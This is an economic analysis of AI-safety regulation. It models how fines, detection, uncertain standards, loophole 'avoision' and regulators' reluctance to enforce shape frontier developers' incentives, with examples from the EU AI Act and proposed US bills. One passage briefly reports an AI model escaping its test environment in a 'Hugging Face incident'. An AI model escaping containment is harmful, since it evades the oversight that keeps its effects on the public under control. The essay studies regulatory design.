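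The choice between a federal floor and a federal ceiling affects what developers do before Congress decides. Suppose a state standard costs 100 to meet and a planned federal standard costs 60. The first 60 of safety work is useful either way, but the other 40 is wasted if Congress enacts a ceiling. If skipping the extra work carries an expected fine of 60 under state law, the developer does it only if the chance of a ceiling is at most one third. Under a floor, the extra work keeps its value, so a believable promise of a floor would strengthen state laws even before Congress acted.

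A temporary ceiling mostly benefits developers that discount the future heavily. Postponing a cost of 100 for three years saves a developer about 14 at an annual discount factor of 0.95, but about 49 at 0.8.

A floor leaves companies with many different state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that favours an override, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that an override would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition urged the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Conflicting rules do impose costs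 on companies, but a federal floor could reduce them by giving states a common set of reports and audits to build on.

### Stricter standards and the ratchet effect

The ratchet effect is a firm's reluctance to perform well because good performance brings a stricter target later. Economists knew it from centrally planned economies, where a factory that beat its quota could expect a higher one the next year. Martin Weitzman modeled it formally in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980).

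Suppose a developer spends 40 a year to meet a safety standard and discovers a better way to test its models. If it shows the regulator how well the method works, the regulator tightens the standard, and compliance costs 90 next year instead of 40. At a discount factor of 0.9, the extra 50 is equivalent to a cost of 45 today. The developer therefore reveals its success only if it gains more than 45 by doing so, for instance from customers who want a safer product. Otherwise it meets the current standard, and the regulator never learns that a stricter one was possible.

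A regulator could avoid this by fixing next year's standard in advance. If it announces today that compliance will cost 65 next year, whatever developers achieve in the meantime, a developer gains nothing by hiding a better method. But the regulator has to choose that standard before it knows what developers can do, so it may set it too low or too high. It will also be tempted to break its promise once a developer has revealed a better method, and the ratchet effect arises because developers expect it to do so.

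The size of the effect depends on how closely the standard follows each developer. If the standard follows the average of five developers, one developer's improvement might raise its own future cost from 40 to 50, a loss worth only 9 today. If the standard follows the best performer, the loss is 45. A single firm would have little influence on the average in an industry with hundreds of firms, but frontier AI has only a handful, so each one can move the average noticeably.

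Codes of practice that follow the industry's own best methods can discourage developers from sharing what they know. The EU's code for general-purpose models asks companies that sign its safety chapter for state-of-the-art evaluations, so one developer's advance can become a duty for all of them. Signing is voluntary. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, while Meta has not signed. A code that tightens quickly could therefore also lose signatories.

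A developer may, however, want the regulator to require its new method if the method would raise its own costs by 10 and its rivals' costs by 50. Regulators should expect developers to publicise methods that are cheap for them and expensive for their rivals, and to keep quiet about the rest.

Lawmakers also tighten rules for reasons unrelated to good performance. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, the deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours in the July bill. A developer that expects such a change may prepare early. Suppose a reporting system built for the 15-day deadline costs 10, one built for 72 hours costs 25, and upgrading later costs 20. The developer builds the faster system at once if it thinks the chance of the shorter deadline is at least 75%.

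When bad news leads to stricter rules, developers have a reason to hide it. If disclosing an incident raises the chance of a new law by 10 percentage points, and that law would cost the developer 500, disclosure has an expected cost of 50, before any fine. To encourage self-reporting, a reduced fine would have to offset this cost too. Developers already face the prospect of stricter rules in New York, where the RAISE Act has a proposed replacement even though it doesn't take effect until January 2027. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that the new bill would add annual outside audits, quarterly reports on research carried out by AI, and certification of filings by a senior officer.

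### Uncertain standards and uncertain scope

A developer may not know what the law requires even when nobody is changing it. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that this uncertainty can lead people to take either too much care or too little. They have a reason to exceed the likely standard, because extra care reduces the chance of falling short of whatever standard a court applies. But uncertainty also gives a careless party some chance of avoiding a sanction, which weakens its reason to take care.

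An example shows both effects. Suppose that reaching a safety level of *s* costs a developer 50*s*², and that its expected fine is 100 if that level is below the standard. The developer knows only that the standard is equally likely to lie anywhere in a given range centred on 1.

| Range of possible standards | Developer's best safety level |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 to 1.4 | 1.25 |
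| 0.2 to 1.8 | about 0.63 |

When the range is narrow, the developer can remove all risk of a fine by raising its care to 1.2, which costs 72 instead of 50. When the range is wide, removing all risk would cost 162, which is more than the fine. Each further increase in care also reduces the risk by less, so the developer takes much less care than the average standard requires. A little vagueness in a duty to test "adequately" may therefore make developers more careful, but a lot of vagueness is likely to make them less careful.

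Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply at all to models still in testing, because it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but that they do once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face incident. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to lead to legal clashes.

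Under the official's reading, whether the Act applies depends on the developer's precautions. Suppose that without secure containment, a model has a 10% chance of escaping and affecting the EU, in which case the fine would be 400. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would accept the Commission's reading, its expected fine is 10% × 50% × 400 = 20. It would pay up to 10 for a precaution that halves the chance of an escape, but it wouldn't pay 100 for containment that prevents escapes completely. The fine would have to be 2,000 for that containment to be worth its cost to the developer.

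If the Act covered testing itself and the Commission detected a quarter of insecure tests, a fine of 400 would be enough. Under the official's reading, the fine has the same weakness as any fine imposed only after an accident. Published guidance could quickly clarify how the Commission interprets the law, but only a court can decide whether that interpretation is right, and that could take years. If the EU wants secure testing, it would do better to amend the Act to cover dangerous tests clearly.

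### Restructuring around the law

Developers can also put themselves outside a law's scope. *Red Teaming AI Policy* classifies ways of doing this under the AI Act that follow the letter of the law but defeat its purpose, which it calls "avoision", a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion".

| Aim | How a company might try |
|---|---|
| **Stay outside the Act's scope** | Put a person or a simple rule-based program between the AI and the user, then argue that the result isn't an AI system |
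| **Qualify for an exemption** | Describe commercial work as research, or release a model as open source while withholding what others need to use it |
| **Fall into a lighter category** | Present an educational product as a general-purpose model, or choose benchmarks that make a model look less capable |

The compute threshold is an obvious rule for developers to game. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer can train a large model and then use it to train a smaller one that performs nearly as well but stays below the threshold. It can also spread training across many devices, which makes the total hard to measure. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so a developer may have ordinary reasons for making one, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the aim was to avoid the threshold.

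Higher fines don't stop lawful restructuring. Suppose compliance costs 100 and restructuring costs 60. The developer defects if the expected fine is 50, but restructures if it is 80 or even 1,000. To get compliance, the regulator must make restructuring cost more than 100 or bring the cost of compliance below 60.

A regulator that is ready to close loopholes can achieve the same thing. If the regulator might close this one soon after the developer restructures, the developer risks paying 60 to restructure and then another 100 to comply. It complies from the start if it thinks the chance of the loophole closing is at least 40%. The prospect of a rule change reduced investment in the delay example, but here it encourages compliance.

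*Red Teaming AI Policy* recommends clearer definitions, technical standards for measuring computing operations, and independent risk assessments. It acknowledges that little avoidance of the AI Act had been documented when the paper was published in 2025, so most of its evidence comes from other fields. For example, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals to give crops similar qualities without falling under the rules. The taxonomy is therefore a good checklist for regulators, but it can't show how often developers avoid the rules in these ways.

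### Gains that grow faster than fines

A fixed fine soon stops deterring a developer whose saving from defection doubles every year. The table starts with a saving of 25 and compares an expected fine that stays at 100 with one that grows by 50% a year, in line with the developer's turnover.

| Year | Saving from defection | Fixed expected fine | Turnover-linked expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
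| 2 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 225 |
| 4 | 200 | 100 | 338 |
| 5 | 400 | 100 | 506 |
| 6 | 800 | 100 | 759 |

The fixed fine fails in the fourth year. Linking it to turnover postpones the failure only until the sixth.

Several American proposals would instead fine developers by the day. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in September. According to Mills, the Schatz–Warner bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with enforceable standards and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set a minimum fine of $1 million per day for deploying a covered model without taking part in a federal evaluation programme,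 according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

| Proposal | Fine per day | Total for one violation lasting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Schatz–Warner bill | Up to $250,000 | Up to $91 million |
| New York's RAISE Act 2.0, first violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $365 million |
| New York's RAISE Act 2.0, later violation | Up to $3 million | Up to $1.1 billion |
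| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million | At least $365 million |

Biometric Update considers $1 million a day enough to hurt even the largest companies. That seems optimistic for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, or about $137 million a day. Under the Schatz–Warner bill, such a company could continue a single violation for 16 years before its fines reached $1.5 billion, or 3% of its annual revenue.

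Daily fines add up as a violation continues, but they don't rise when the developer's daily gain does. If the probability of detection is 25%, the maximum daily fine under the Schatz–Warner bill amounts to an expected fine of $62,500 a day. This deters a violation that saves the developer $50,000 a day, however long it lasts. If the saving grows to $100,000 a day, the fine no longer deters the violation, and the developer's expected net gain increases with each day it continues.

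Daily fines also depend on when the count begins. If it begins when the regulator sends a notice, a developer can defect until the notice arrives and then comply, paying almost nothing. If it begins with the violation, the developer risks a large bill covering every day the violation went undetected. Lawmakers would also have to decide how long a skipped test counts as a violation. A reasonable rule would be to count from the model's release until the developer runs the test or withdraws the model.

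A daily fine set as a percentage of turnover would grow with both the length of the violation and the size of the company. A fine based on the revenue of the violating model would match the developer's incentives most closely, since that revenue is usually what makes an early release worthwhile. But a developer that sells access to several models together could dispute how much revenue comes from each.

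### Why a regulator may relent

A policy is time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce in advance but no longer the best one to carry out later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this problem central to economic policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams there. If people build houses anyway, the government will want to protect them, and people who foresee this ignore the announcement.

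In a single round, the regulator was tempted to save money on inspections. Over several years, it may also be tempted to forgive a violation it has found. Suppose a developer has violated the standard, and the legal work and political trouble of imposing the fine would be a loss of 60 to the regulator. If the regulator waives the fine, developers stop complying from next year on and do harm of 50 a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, that future harm is worth 950 today, so a regulator that counts the harm in all future years imposes the fine. An official who counts only next year's harm values it at 47.5 and waives the fine. If a foreign government's threats raise the loss from imposing the fine to 1,000, even the regulator that counts all future years waives it.

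Developers that expect the regulator to relent will discount the fine in advance, just as they discount a promise to inspect that they doubt.

American pressure on European enforcement is the clearest current case. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. The Commission announced the fine amid growing criticism from his administration, so it doesn't always give in. But a threat can influence which cases it opens next, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a case was dropped for political reasons or for lack of evidence.

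The executive order on state AI laws puts similar pressure on American states. If a state values its AI law less than the broadband funds it would lose by enforcing it, the state has a reason to repeal the law or leave it unenforced. The states that resist will tend to be those that depend least on the money, which aren't necessarily the states where developers are based.

### Early enforcement, delegation and automatic updates

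Supporters of early enforcement argue that a regulator should establish its reputation before pressure builds. Soares describes a letter in which researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. A full case may take two years, so in those months the Commission could set the tone only by opening cases and demanding information.

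An early fine has the most influence when developers know little about the regulator, but it can backfire if officials rush it and a court annuls it. The AI Office has to choose its cases carefully because it has few people. A Commission official told Soares that 34 of the office's 145 staff worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Touzet wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That makes sense for the gravest risks, but those companies are also the most likely to have a government's backing.

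Delegation gives the decision to someone with less reason to relent. Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a government may gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example above, an official who cares only about next year but gives harm twice the usual weight would count it as 95 instead of 47.5, and so would impose the fine at a cost of 60. The official would still give in if the cost rose to 1,000, so delegation also has to protect the decision-maker from the threat. The Commission is poorly protected because it negotiates the EU's trade deals as well as enforcing the AI Act. A separate agency would have less reason to weigh tariffs against a fine.

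Jiang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Stackelberg Games with the Third Party*, propose an outside body that penalises a leader for breaking its promise. They study a firm, the leader, that announces its output and a rival that responds. By their formulas, if the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 20 to make, the leader earns 800 by announcing an output of 40 and keeping to it. Once the rival has committed to 20 units, the leader can cut its own output to 30 and earn 900. A rival that foresees this won't believe the announcement. If the leader first pays a deposit of 100, which it loses by changing its output, it no longer gains from the change. When the game repeats, the outside body reduces the leader's earnings further each time the leader breaks its promise.

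This idea is harder to apply to a public regulator. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an industry association, a government department or a bank could act as the third party. But an industry association would welcome an AI regulator relenting, and a government department might be the one pressing it to relent. A court could act as the third party if the law let outsiders sue when the regulator fails to act without explanation. Fining the regulator would cut its budget and weaken enforcement further, so the penalty might have to be a binding order to reopen the case.

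The American proposals offer only partial independence. The Schatz–Warner board would sit inside the Department of Commerce, whose head the president appoints. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary in the same department who could license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). State enforcement provides another kind of protection. If three states each had an independent 30% chance of acting on a serious violation, the chance that at least one would act would be 66%. A federal floor on standards would preserve this protection, while a federal ceiling would leave developers with only one authority to persuade.

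A fine cap linked to turnover rises automatically, without a vote, so nobody has to defend the increase against lobbying. Updating technical standards automatically is riskier, because a formula can become outdated or invite gaming, as the compute threshold does. If the formula follows the best developer's results, it also brings back the ratchet effect. It would be safer to link fines to figures that developers already report to investors and have people review the technical standards.

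Bills in Congress differ on who should update the rules. Warner's separate bill from July would have a risk board periodically reassess the technical evaluations, as King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require Congress to approve any new definition of the models it covers. A board can respond to a new danger within months, but developers can also lobby it more quietly. Congress is slower, which protects the definition from sudden changes but may leave it out of date.

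The value of flexibility depends on how quickly the technology changes. Suppose a standard fixed for a year has a 30% chance of becoming outdated, which would cause the public a loss of 40 per developer. The average loss is then 12 per developer. A regulator that can change the standard at any time avoids this loss, but suppose the uncertainty makes 20% of developers delay their safety work, with a loss of 50 for each one that delays. The average loss is then 10, so flexibility is slightly better. If the chance of the standard becoming outdated were only 20%, the fixed standard would be better, with an average loss of 8.

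A regulator can get part of both benefits by fixing the timetable and leaving the technical content open. It could revise its required tests once a year, with six months' notice, while the statute fixed the start dates and the method of calculating fines. Developers would know when the rules might change and what a violation would cost. Sudden dangers would need a separate emergency power, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act that would let the commerce secretary suspend development posing an "imminent catastrophic risk". If officials used that power for ordinary updates, developers would again have reason to wait before investing.
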